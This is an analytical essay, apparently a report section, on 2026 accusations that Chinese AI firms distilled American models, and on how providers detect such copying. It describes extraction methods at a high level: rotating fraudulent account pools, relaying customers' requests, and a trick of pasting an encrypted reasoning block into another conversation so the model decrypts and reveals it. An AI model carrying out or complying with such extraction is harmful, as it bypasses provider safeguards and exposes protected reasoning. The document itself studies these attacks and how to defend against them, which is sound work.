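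In their advisory, the three US agencies object instead that the figure does not account for the true cost of the data DeepSeek got through extensive distillation, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). If "cost" means what DeepSeek paid for answers, the omission is probably small. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for o1 when it launched the model's API. At that price, a dataset as large as the one DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1, about 4.3 billion tokens, would have cost $258,000, or less than 5% of the published total. DeepSeek would have paid more if it discarded some of the answers, or less if it got them through shared subscriptions.

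The objection is stronger if "cost" means the cost of creating the teacher model. OpenAI spent heavily to build models that give good answers, and a company that trains on those answers gets some of the benefit without paying for the research. A country with no stronger model to learn from would then be misled if it expected to catch up for $5.6 million.

Neither reading explains the low computing cost DeepSeek reported for V3, $5.6 million. Pretraining accounts for about 96% of the GPU hours, and DeepSeek says it pretrained V3-Base on web pages and e-books. OpenAI's answers would have been most useful in post-training, which took 5,000 of the nearly 2.8 million GPU hours. FDD argues that the distillation allegation contradicts DeepSeek's claims of low cost and modest hardware, because the company may have relied on Western models instead of its own chips. For that argument to hold for V3,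 DeepSeek would have had to either use a rival's answers on a large scale in pretraining, which it denies, or understate its GPU hours. A fair comparison would set the $5.6 million against the computing cost of one final training run at an American company, but OpenAI has not published that figure for GPT-4o or o1.

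## The accusations of 2026 and the evidence offered for them

OpenAI's February letter mainly concerned DeepSeek. By the end of September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and three US agencies had between them accused eight Chinese companies, and the largest campaign Anthropic reported had grown from 13 million exchanges to 151 million. The accusers have published totals, dates and descriptions of methods, but not the requests, account records or network data behind them, so outsiders can only check whether the claims are consistent with one another and with the companies' model release dates.

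### February to June

Google's February threat report described one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts but did not name a company. On 23 February Anthropic named three companies, attributing over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. Moonshot's requests covered coding, tool use, computer vision and agents that operate a computer. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against marking criteria. It also asked for "censorship-safe" alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders, which Anthropic thought DeepSeek would use to train its own models to avoid those subjects.

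Anthropic described its evidence in general terms. It had matched internet addresses, infrastructure and request metadata (information sent with a request, other than its text), and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own services. It said metadata led it to specific DeepSeek researchers and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. For MiniMax, it compared the timing of the traffic with the company's public product plans. Anthropic noticed that campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

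The White House made its own accusation in April. According to 4o4-ai, a website that summarizes press reports, a memo by Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, described "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" run mainly from China.

In a June letter to US senators, Anthropic accused Alibaba of distilling Claude. The News International's *Alibaba's 28.8m exchanges reveal China's AI extraction strategy* dates the letter to 10 June. According to Constantin (2026), *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, Anthropic attributed the campaign to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory. Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic vs Alibaba*, which cites Reuters. That averages 640,000 exchanges a day, or about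 26 a day per account. The requests concerned software development, reasoning and multi-step tasks. Anthropic also warned that the campaign could help Chinese developers approach the abilities of Mythos, its model for advanced cybersecurity work, although it later said it had seen no attempts to distill Mythos.

### The September charges

In early September the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of taking billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies judged that the Chinese government probably knew. They allege that Alibaba wanted to improve its models at software engineering, customer-service dialogue and creating images and characters, and that StepFun used Claude and GPT-5 models to improve its Step 4 model's coding. Z.AI, known in China as Zhipu, allegedly took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5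 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026 to develop its models' reasoning, according to Help Net Security.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accuses seven companies and describes their methods in more detail. Anthropic released it on 10 September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*.

Alibaba allegedly used a fixed prompt in each request to make Claude write out its reasoning between text tags before answering, and then turned the results into fine-tuning examples for Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. At its peak, the campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic moved to another.

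Anthropic says Moonshot forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and showed them Claude's answers as if they came from Kimi. Over ten days, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan, and it kept at least some of the exchanges for training. DeepSeek allegedly did the same to selected users who reached its models through programming tools such as Claude Code and OpenCode. The phone maker Xiaomi allegedly saved its users' sessions and replayed them to Claude, but did not give the users Claude's answers.

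Anthropic says Zhipu recorded Claude's reasoning traces and had Claude clean them up, write tasks and grade answers. Before releasing its GLM 5.3 model, Zhipu tried to collect cybersecurity answers from Claude Fable 5, which has stricter safeguards in that field. It gave up and turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model. SenseTime allegedly bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. MiniMax allegedly used a shell company to set up a reseller that offered OpenAI's and Anthropic's models but not MiniMax's. Anthropic infers that MiniMax wanted to harvest customers' conversations, though reselling models that are officially unavailable in China could be profitable in itself.

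OpenAI accused Moonshot on 30 September in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. It had noticed a small amount of suspicious activity on 1 July, followed by 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. By 28 July it had linked related prompts to over 15,000 users and stopped the campaign. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*, OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" to people associated with Moonshot but did not know whether one group was behind the whole campaign.

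The operators wanted the reasoning that OpenAI hides. OpenAI sends this reasoning to the customer's software as an encrypted block, and the software returns the block with the next request so that OpenAI does not have to store it. The operators copied a block from one conversation into another and asked the model to decrypt it and write it out. Anthropic describes almost the same trick in its cases against Moonshot and DeepSeek.

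| Accuser, 2026 | Accused | Period | Volume | What the accused wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | DeepSeek | Before 23 February | Over 150,000 exchanges | Reasoning, grading, censored topics |
| Anthropic, February | Moonshot | Before 23 February | Over 3.4 million exchanges | Coding, tool use, vision |
| Anthropic, February | MiniMax | Before 23 February | Over 13 million exchanges | Coding, tool use |
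| Anthropic, June (from Punto Informatico) | Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million exchanges | Coding, reasoning, multi-step tasks |
| NSA, CISA and FBI, September | Six companies | Since late 2024 | Billions of tokens | Reasoning, coding, specialized functions |
| Anthropic, September | Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million exchanges | Traces from Opus 4.6 and 4.7 |
| Anthropic, September | Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million exchanges | Traces, answers to its own customers |
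| Anthropic, September | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million exchanges | Traces, answers to its own customers |
| Anthropic, September | Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million exchanges | Traces, grading, cybersecurity |
| Anthropic, September | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 exchanges | Training data built from users' sessions |
| OpenAI, September | People associated with Moonshot, in part | 1 to 28 July | 16,000 requests in two days | Hidden reasoning |

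### The replies

Moonshot has given the most specific denial. According to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, Moonshot told Chinese media that Kimi K3, the large model it released in July, had improved because of changes to its architecture, not distillation. This denial only addresses the cause of K3's gains, so Moonshot could have trained on Claude's answers and still believe that the architecture mattered more.

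Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, declined in July to conclude that Moonshot had trained on his company's outputs, calling it "too early" to judge, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. OpenAI made its accusation about two months later.

China's foreign ministry called the White House's April charge "slander", according to 4o4-ai. When US Commerce Department officials raised the issue privately in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation but said they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual-property theft. They made no concrete commitments, a US official told Reuters, whose report appeared in The Straits Times. China's internet regulator and industry ministry did not answer Reuters' questions.

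Beijing has also accused American companies of distilling Chinese models. Thinking Machines' open use of Kimi K2.5 shows that distillation happens in both directions, but it isn't comparable to the alleged use of fake accounts. American companies also accuse one another. According to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*, OpenAI brought up Elon Musk's courtroom admission about xAI's training when it announced that it would end the programming company Cursor's access to its models.

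### Linking traffic to a company

Anthropic probably has better evidence of who sent the requests than it has published. It can see the text of each request and the account that sent it, and some of its examples are too detailed to have come from traffic patterns. One person who thought they were using Kimi allegedly asked it to analyse video of a single individual from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. Another, who thought they were using DeepSeek, exposed live credentials for a Russian government database. The people and organizations involved could recognize these incidents, so inventing them would be riskier than inventing a round number.

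The companies' use of Claude as a programming assistant may have revealed more to Anthropic. SenseTime allegedly had Claude write its distillation software and then launch and monitor training runs. Those sessions could show where the collected answers went, which Anthropic could not learn from the answers alone. Anthropic also claims that Zhipu's employees switched to other models because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. This suggests that Anthropic read the employees' discussions or instructions, but it does not explain how it learned their reasons.

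Shared resellers make attribution harder. Anthropic found that some accounts in Alibaba's second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, and in February it described a network of more than 20,000 accounts that mixed distillation with ordinary customers' traffic. Counting every request from a shared account as Alibaba's would inflate Alibaba's total. The fixed prompt Alibaba allegedly used would help Anthropic identify Alibaba's requests, but Anthropic has not said how it divided the traffic or how much uncertainty remains.

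A company can publish more evidence without revealing everything. For a network of deceptive dating apps, Anthropic's September report lists domains and an internet address that other companies can check, but it provides no such list for its distillation cases.

OpenAI offers less support for its attribution. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, found no technical evidence or reasoning for naming Moonshot, and OpenAI declined to share more "for security reasons". Tom's Hardware noted that OpenAI also didn't disclose which models the operators targeted, how often they succeeded or how many of the users it linked to Moonshot.

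Outside researchers have confirmed that the method worked. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, a paper dated 10 August, reported tests on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to Tom's Hardware. The researchers passed a strong model's encrypted reasoning to a weaker model from the same company, and the weaker model wrote it out in plain text. They ran the tests in early July and could not repeat them after the companies acknowledged their report. Their work makes OpenAI's description of the method credible but does not identify who used it. Security researchers might have produced some of the low-volume activity OpenAI saw in early July, but they are unlikely to explain 4,000 users in two days.

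Anthropic's accusation offers some support, since both companies linked the same method to Moonshot in the same month. But the two accusations are not fully independent, because the companies share information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum.

### Dates that do not fit

The agencies write that "between late 2024 and mid-2025" DeepSeek distilled twelve American models to train R1 and V3. Several of those models were released after that period. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September, and OpenAI released GPT-5 in August, so nobody outside those companies could have collected these models' answers through an API by mid-2025.

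R1 came out on 20 January 2025. Of the twelve, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and possibly "GPT-4 Mini" were available by then. OpenAI has never sold a model called "GPT-4 Mini", but it sold GPT-4o mini from 2024 and GPT-4.1 mini from 2025.

Later versions explain part of this. DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025 and used the V3 name for a series of models, ending with V3.2 in December 2025. V3.2 could have learned from all twelve teachers. But the agencies describe R1 as a model released in early 2025, and in the same passage they dispute the $5.6 million training cost, which is the figure for the original V3. Even if they meant the later versions, they would have to extend the campaign's dates by several months. They may have combined evidence from different periods. If so, most of the list concerns models other than the two that caused alarm in January 2025.

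The charge against MiniMax has a similar problem. The agencies list Gemini 3 Pro among the models used to improve MiniMax's M2, but MiniMax released M2 in October 2025 and Google did not release Gemini 3 Pro until November. MiniMax could have used Gemini 3 Pro only to improve a later version, such as M2.1.

Other entries suggest that nobody checked the lists carefully. Moonshot's list includes both "Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image" and "Nano Banana", two names for the same Google model. It also includes GPT-3, a 2020 model that a company able to query GPT-5 Pro would have had little reason to distill. The agencies may have copied the names from a menu or settings file in a company's internal software. A name in such a file would show that staff could choose the model, but not that anyone trained on its answers.

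These mistakes make the advisory a poor guide to which American model contributed to which Chinese one, but they do not show that the campaigns never happened.

### Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5

The most consequential of these claims is the agencies' allegation that Moonshot used "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train Kimi K3. Kratsios had already made the accusation in July, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. He said Moonshot had built an internal platform that switched quickly between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers criticized Kratsios for producing no evidence, and that some pointed to K3's technical innovations.

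Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, 37 days later. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, so Moonshot almost certainly started pretraining it before Fable 5 was available. Fable 5's answers could therefore have influenced only the last stages of training.

Five weeks is enough for that, because fine-tuning on a dataset like DeepSeek's takes only days with a modest number of chips. Moonshot could have collected answers in June, added them to its fine-tuning data and released K3 in mid-July. Lambert is probably right to doubt that Fable was K3's teacher if "teacher" means the main source of K3's abilities.

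Moonshot may have had even less time. The News International reported that the US Commerce Department banned deployment of Fable and Mythos two days after Anthropic's letter of 10 June. If so, Moonshot could have queried Fable for about three days before the ban, plus any time between the end of the ban and K3's release.

Anthropic's September report does not support the claim that Moonshot distilled Fable either. Anthropic says that Moonshot sent the vast majority of its relayed requests to Opus, and that the campaigns it attributed to Chinese companies targeted Opus-class models. It names only Zhipu as trying to distill Fable. Yet the agencies' list of Moonshot's teacher models contains no Opus model newer than 4.1. The government may have intelligence that Anthropic lacks or chose not to publish. Until one of them explains the difference, the case that Moonshot distilled some Claude model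 is much stronger than the case that it distilled Fable.

K3 sometimes calls itself Claude. A screenshot of this spread online after the release, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the American AI safety organization Redwood Research, found the same claim in a significant share of the answers he analysed, according to The Insider. This is consistent with training on Claude's answers, but Moonshot could have collected them from any earlier Claude model or from public web pages. If Anthropic is right about the relayed requests, some answers that Moonshot's own service labelled "Kimi" may also have come from Claude. Testing the downloaded weights would rule that out.

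OpenAI's accusation adds little to the case about K3. Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI* raises the possibility that Moonshot used OpenAI's models to train K3. But the surge of requests on 24 and 25 July came more than a week after K3's release, so the responses could only have helped train an update or a later model.

### What a count of exchanges measures

The number of exchanges doesn't show how many of Claude's answers were used for training, because a customer may also discard an answer, show it to a user or paste it into a program. Anthropic's September totals include several of these uses. Moonshot relayed requests to Claude and gave the answers to its customers, and Anthropic says Moonshot saved "at least a portion" of those answers. Zhipu had 3 million exchanges in one ten-day period and used most of them to clean traces it had already collected, so the number of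 distinct training examples was probably far lower. Alibaba also used Claude to develop its research software, which would break Anthropic's terms but isn't necessarily distillation.

Exchanges vary in how much they contain. If a coding session takes 50 exchanges, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would amount to about 3 million sessions, and Alibaba would probably have discarded the failed ones. If each exchange were instead a complete answer of 5,000 tokens, the total would be 755 billion tokens, about 175 times the size of the dataset DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1.

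Anthropic's two totals for Alibaba also need explaining. In June it counted 28.8 million exchanges up to 5 June, and in September it counted more than 151 million from May to July. If the first count was complete, Alibaba must have sent at least 122 million in the 56 days after 5 June, averaging 2.2 million a day. That is possible, since Anthropic put the peak at nearly 3 million a day. But it would mean that the largest campaign Anthropic had reported more than tripled its daily rate after Anthropic found it. Alternatively, Anthropic may have discovered later that more of the earlier traffic belonged to Alibaba.

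The new figures weaken Lambert's argument that DeepSeek had collected too little to matter. Anthropic now attributes 80 times as many exchanges to DeepSeek as it did in February, and says they took place over only 14 days. Even if DeepSeek kept only one in ten, it would have more examples than it used to fine-tune R1. Whether the exchanges improved its models depends on what they contained and what DeepSeek already had. Anthropic says its research found that fewer exchanges can produce significant gains, but its report gives no figures for that claim.

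### What Chinese researchers published themselves

In November, Reuters instead reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, according to The Straits Times. These records identify the teacher and student models, and some give the number of examples used. Anyone can read the Shanghai Jiao Tong University paper on training a Qwen model with o1's answers without having to trust OpenAI's account of who sent the requests.

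The documents also show that distillation has spread beyond university experiments. Reuters found Chinese companies writing software to automate it and specialist workers preparing the training material. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for more advanced companies' breakthroughs. Neither their university nor Alibaba responded to Reuters' requests for comment.

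But open records contain only what their writers were willing to publish. The Shanghai team used 10,750 training examples, while Anthropic's September count for Alibaba is about 14,000 times as large. The cases Reuters described involve research projects and smaller models, and include no evidence about fake accounts, disguised routers or the training of a flagship model such as K3. Reuters noted that distillation is common in other countries, so a similar search of American papers would also find models trained on GPT-4's answers.

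The evidence overlaps most at Alibaba. Its researchers published their work with OpenAI's models in April 2025, a year before the campaign Anthropic reported. They knew how to distill an American model and saw no need to hide it. This makes it more believable that Alibaba would also train on Claude's answers, but it is not evidence of the alleged scale.

The agencies say the Chinese government likely knew about the campaigns, which is a weaker claim than saying it ordered them. The News International went further, reading Anthropic's phrase about attacks "growing in intensity and sophistication" as a sign of state involvement, but Anthropic had used the same words in February about campaigns it attributed to companies. Reuters found that government documents encourage distillation without telling companies to distill American models. In January 2026, for example, eight agencies issued a policy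 package for AI in manufacturing that supports training, fine-tuning and distillation for industrial uses. A factory could follow that policy by distilling an open Qwen model into a smaller one, with no American company involved.

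## Detecting copying in live traffic and in finished models

A developer that suspects copying can search its own logs, which record the requests each account sent, or examine the rival's finished model, which may contain traces of the model it was trained to imitate. The accusations made in 2026 are based mostly on logs.

### Why a single request looks ordinary

In February Anthropic published a prompt similar to those it had seen in distillation campaigns. It begins "You are an expert data analyst combining statistical rigor with deep domain knowledge" and asks for conclusions backed by complete reasoning. A legitimate customer, such as a bank, could send the same text. Anthropic became suspicious because variations of the prompt arrived tens of thousands of times, through hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

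Grading requests are also hard to classify. A teacher who asks Claude to mark essays and explain the marks sends much the same request as a distiller collecting grades to train a model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) calls detection a significant technical challenge for this reason.

The text of a request reveals even less when it comes from a real customer, as with the conversations that Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly relayed to Claude. Someone debugging a program through Kimi really wanted it debugged, and the request was distillation only because of how it was routed and how the answer was later used.

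Counting requests per account can also miss copying. unwire.hk's *Anthropic 揭 7 大 Claude 濫用類別 由網絡攻擊到導彈研發* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of Anthropic's September report, attributes Zhipu's alleged 3.4 million exchanges to 273 accounts, or about 730 a day each. The accounts in Moonshot's alleged ten-day relay averaged five or six requests a day. A cap on heavy use might have caught Zhipu's accounts, but Moonshot's would have looked like those of casual users.

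### The grey market in access

American developers do not sell their leading models in China, and resellers called transfer stations meet the demand. A transfer station forwards each request through one of its own accounts, so the developer sees the station's account and location instead of the customer's. Many customers may be ordinary programmers who want a better coding assistant. SCSP cautions that the presence of a transfer station does not prove that every customer behind it is distilling.

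Transfer stations need many accounts because developers limit each account's usage and ban the accounts they catch. Help Net Security reports that the US agencies' September advisory describes pools of premium accounts, with central software that sends each request to whichever service has capacity left. Anthropic calls such a network a "hydra cluster" because a new account replaces each one it bans.

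Some of the accounts are subscriptions with a flat monthly fee, which covers the developer's costs because most subscribers use far less than their limit. A subscription shared by many strangers can run near its limit all day, so each answer costs the users much less than it would through the API. The developer may then lose money on the account as well as supplying training data to a rival.

### Signals across many accounts

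The first four signals below come from Anthropic's February post, and the other two come from the agencies' advisory. The last column lists honest customers who could also trigger each signal.

| Signal | Why copying produces it | Who else produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Large volume on a few skills | A training set needs many examples of the skill the student lacks | A law firm that uses the model only to review contracts |
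| Repeated prompt structures | A script puts thousands of questions into one template | Almost any business application |
| Coordinated timing | One program shares out work among many accounts | A company with several API keys |
| Shared payment methods | One buyer pays for the pool | A university department |
| Use without idle periods | Scripts run day and night | A customer-service bot |
| New subscriptions that quickly reach their limits | The operator wants full value before a ban | A programmer starting a large project |

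The timing of requests may be a better sign of distillation than their number. *Inference-Layer Security* (2026) models a distilling account and a heavy but honest user. They have similar numbers of sessions a day (four against five) and requests per session (33 against 25). But the distiller's requests come about 3 seconds apart, with a variation of 8 seconds, while the honest user's come about 12 seconds apart, with a variation of 45. These figures are settings in a model, not measurements of real customers. The modelled honest user also sends only 25% of requests through the API, so a business whose software calls the API all day would look much more like the distiller.

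A developer can also test a whole batch of traffic by comparing its spread of topics and phrasing with that of normal use. According to Didit's *The Hydra Account Problem*, Liu, Guo and Dong tried this in June 2026 and reported detecting every batch made up entirely of extraction requests, with a false-positive rate of 0.3%. Didit sells identity checks, which it argues traffic analysis needs as a complement. Transfer stations mix distillation with unrelated requests, so the test would probably work less well on their traffic.

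### Few copiers among many customers

Even an accurate detector mostly flags innocent people when copying is rare. Suppose a developer has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 100 are copying, and its detector catches 95% of the copiers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It flags 95 copying accounts and 9,999 honest ones, or 10,094 in all. The chance that a flagged account is copying is:

(0.95 × 0.0001) / (0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.0094

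That is less than 1%. Requiring several signals together helps a great deal, provided that each one catches 95% of copiers, wrongly flags 1% of honest accounts, and errs independently of the others:

| Rule | Copying accounts flagged | Honest accounts flagged | Share of flagged accounts that are copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signal, 1% false positives | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| One signal, 0.1% false positives | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% |
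| Two signals, 1% each | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| Three signals, 1% each | 86 | 1 | 99% |

In practice, false positives from different detection signals are not independent. A customer-service bot runs all night, repeats one template and sticks to one subject, so it would trigger three signals for a single innocent reason.

Anthropic says its classifiers wrongly flag fewer than 0.1%, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026). If that means 0.1% of honest accounts, more than nine in ten flagged accounts in this example would still be innocent. If it means 0.1% of flagged accounts, almost all flagged accounts would be copiers. Copying may also be more common than the example assumes, since Anthropic has attributed almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to Alibaba's spring campaign alone. With 10,000 copiers among the million accounts, about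 half the accounts flagged by the 1% detector would be copiers.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates from early evidence that the company's newer methods have cut the data distillers harvest by around 90% to 99%. Anthropic can count only the harvesting it detects, so the true reduction would be smaller if some campaigns had moved to accounts it has not noticed.

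### What linking accounts adds

Accounts are easier to judge in groups. Suppose the million accounts fall into 10,000 groups of 100, each connected by something like a payment card, and the 100 copiers make up one group. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of honest accounts flags one account in an average honest group. If its errors are independent, the chance that it flags ten or more in such a group is about 1 in 13 million. A developer that investigated only groups with at least ten flags would almost never investigate an honest one, and would still find the copiers even if the detector caught only 30% of them.

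But errors within a group are often related. If one of a company's accounts looks suspicious because of the company's software, its other accounts probably do too. Linking accounts therefore protects individual customers well, but protects organizations that run many similar accounts less.

Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, an independent researcher's preprint, tested a way to link accounts using only the times when requests arrive and answers finish. Suppose eight copies of a script share 40 accounts. At most eight accounts are busy at once, and when one goes quiet another soon starts. The total number of requests in progress is therefore steadier than it would be for 40 unrelated customers. Khilar measures this with a ratio:

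*R* = (variance of the pool's total requests in progress) / (sum of the variances of the individual accounts)

*R* is about 1 for unrelated customers and lower for accounts that take turns. If each script spends three quarters of its time waiting for answers and picks accounts at random, *R* is about 0.25.

Khilar planted simulated campaigns in the records of a real AI service, in three one-hour samples with between 1,611 and 3,069 active accounts. The method started with a fifth of a campaign's accounts, as if another alarm had exposed them, and ranked all other accounts by how closely their timing matched. For several common ways of dividing requests among accounts, it ranked a random campaign account above a random outside account 94% to 100% of the time, using 20 minutes of data. This could help a developer a great deal, because Khilar's earlier test of prompt content identified only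 12% to 31% of a campaign's accounts.

Searching without a first suspect worked much less well. It missed the planted campaigns in most tests, though it found a real group of 46 accounts that had each completed between 183 and 191 requests in an hour, almost all to one model. One program was almost certainly distributing requests among them, but Khilar could not tell who ran it and notes that this may have been legitimate on that service. If legitimate shared setups outnumber campaigns ten to one, about nine in ten groups found this way will be legitimate. Khilar therefore recommends using timing to find more accounts after something else has flagged one, and never as the only evidence for an accusation.

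### What mistakes cost

Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts for violations of all kinds between July and December 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). It received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans, about 3% of the appeals and 0.1% of the bans. The number of wrongful bans is probably higher, because most banned users never appealed, and someone with a free account may have gone elsewhere instead.

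Students, researchers and small firms are especially exposed to harm from anti-distillation controls. Anthropic has tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups because fraudsters most often used those routes to set up accounts. A student without the right documents may lose cheap access that a large company would not need. A researcher who measures how often a model gives biased answers has to send thousands of nearly identical prompts, as a distiller would. A ban of a few days can cause an outage for all the customers of a firm that has built its product on Claude. Radar Digital says Anthropic may also charge for legitimate requests that it blocks, even when the model returns no answer.

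The agencies also suggest that providers quietly give suspected distillers worse answers. A researcher suspected by mistake might then unknowingly publish wrong results. The agencies recognize this risk and advise providers to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about changes to a model.

### Sharing indicators between rivals

No single provider sees a whole campaign. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that, according to the agencies, the accused companies sent requests through the developers' own APIs, cloud providers, aggregators (services that offer many companies' models through one account) and transfer stations. A distiller might collect code from Claude, mathematics from GPT and image descriptions from Gemini, so each developer would see one moderately busy customer. If a customer reaches Claude through a cloud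 company, that company holds the billing details that could link the account to others.

Developers can fill some of these gaps by exchanging indicators, such as internet addresses, domains, the names of resellers, and patterns in the volume and timing of requests. If Anthropic bans a pool of accounts, OpenAI can check whether anyone has opened accounts with it from the same addresses. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it was sharing technical indicators with other laboratories, cloud providers and authorities. In April, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were exchanging information through the Frontier Model Forum. OpenAI confirmed its part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment, according to the Hindustan Times version of the story, *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. Cybersecurity companies have long shared information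 about attackers this way. Sharing also spreads mistakes, since an honest firm that one developer wrongly flags could lose access to all three.

American antitrust law leaves considerable room for companies to share information about cyber threats. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, but in 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They distinguished this technical data from prices, output and business plans. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 goes further and exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange threat indicators for cybersecurity purposes. It does not protect price-fixing, boycotts or the exchange of customer lists.

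The 2015 Act may not cover distillation, because its definition of a threat excludes conduct that only violates consumer terms of service. Using stolen API keys or trying to decrypt hidden reasoning has a good chance of counting as a threat, but signing up honestly and training a rival model on the answers probably does not. The exemption also depends on Congress, which let the Act lapse at the end of September 2025 and revived it in November.

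The safest course is for companies to share technical facts and decide separately whom to ban. An agreement to refuse the same customers would look more like a boycott, especially if those customers were also competitors. In September 2026, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). The suit concerns a different kind of cooperation, but it shows that customers will challenge agreements among these companies in court.

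### When a model gives another model's name

A distilled model has its own weights, so outsiders can't match its files to the original's. They have to compare how the two models behave, and similar behaviour can have several causes. Investigators can identify a pirated film or program more directly because the copy contains the same material as the original. They can compute a short code, called a hash, from each file, which is always the same for identical files and practically never the same for different ones. Hashes would also identify stolen weights if the thief left them unchanged.

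The simplest clue to copying is a model that gives the wrong name, as Kimi K3 does when it calls itself Claude, but a model can also learn the wrong name from chatbot conversations posted on the web. In December 2023, users found that Google's Gemini Pro sometimes said it was Baidu's Wenxin when asked in Chinese, though few people concluded that Google had copied Baidu. The same month, xAI's Grok refused a request by citing OpenAI's policies, and an xAI engineer said the cause was ChatGPT text on the web. Musk later admitted that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's technology, so web text may not have been the whole explanation.

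A wrong name is stronger evidence of deliberate copying if models that were not deliberately distilled rarely make the same mistake. Suppose 60% of deliberately distilled models sometimes give their teacher's name, as do 30% of models trained on the teacher's answers only through web data. Someone who thought deliberate copying was 50% likely should raise that estimate to 67% after seeing the wrong name. Nobody has measured these rates well. Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, tried to trick models into contradicting their stated identity and also compared their answers with GPT-4o's. Most of the well-known models they tested showed signs of heavy distillation, with Claude, Gemini and ByteDance's Doubao as exceptions, so the results cannot show which companies copied on purpose.

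### Similar answers and statistical fingerprints

Models have recognizable styles of wording and layout. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), Sun and colleagues trained a classifier to tell which of five models (ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini or DeepSeek) had written a text. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. However, identifying which model wrote a text does not reveal what that model was trained on.

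Researchers at Copyleaks, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, applied a similar method to the DeepSeek dispute in 2025. They trained three classifiers on text from the Claude, Gemini, Llama and OpenAI model families, and counted a result only when all three agreed. On new text from those four families, the false-positive rate was 0.04%. The classifiers attributed 74.2% of the tested texts from DeepSeek's R1 to OpenAI.

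The 0.04% error rate does not apply to R1, because R1 belongs to none of the four families. The relevant rate is how often the classifiers would attribute an independently trained model to OpenAI, and measuring that would take many models with known histories. The classifiers found no match for 99.3% of the text from Microsoft's Phi-4, which Copyleaks took as a sign of independent training, but Microsoft's report on Phi-4 describes GPT-4 as its teacher. The method therefore seems able to miss a model trained on another model's output, perhaps because training on a teacher's mathematical output does not always transfer its style.

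It could also make the opposite mistake. R1 might write like an OpenAI model because DeepSeek collected OpenAI's answers, because V3-Base's web training data contained them, or because both companies rewarded similar answers in training. A model can also pick up another model's style without gaining much of its ability, so even proof that R1's style came from OpenAI would be little evidence of where its reasoning came from.

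### Watermarks that survive training

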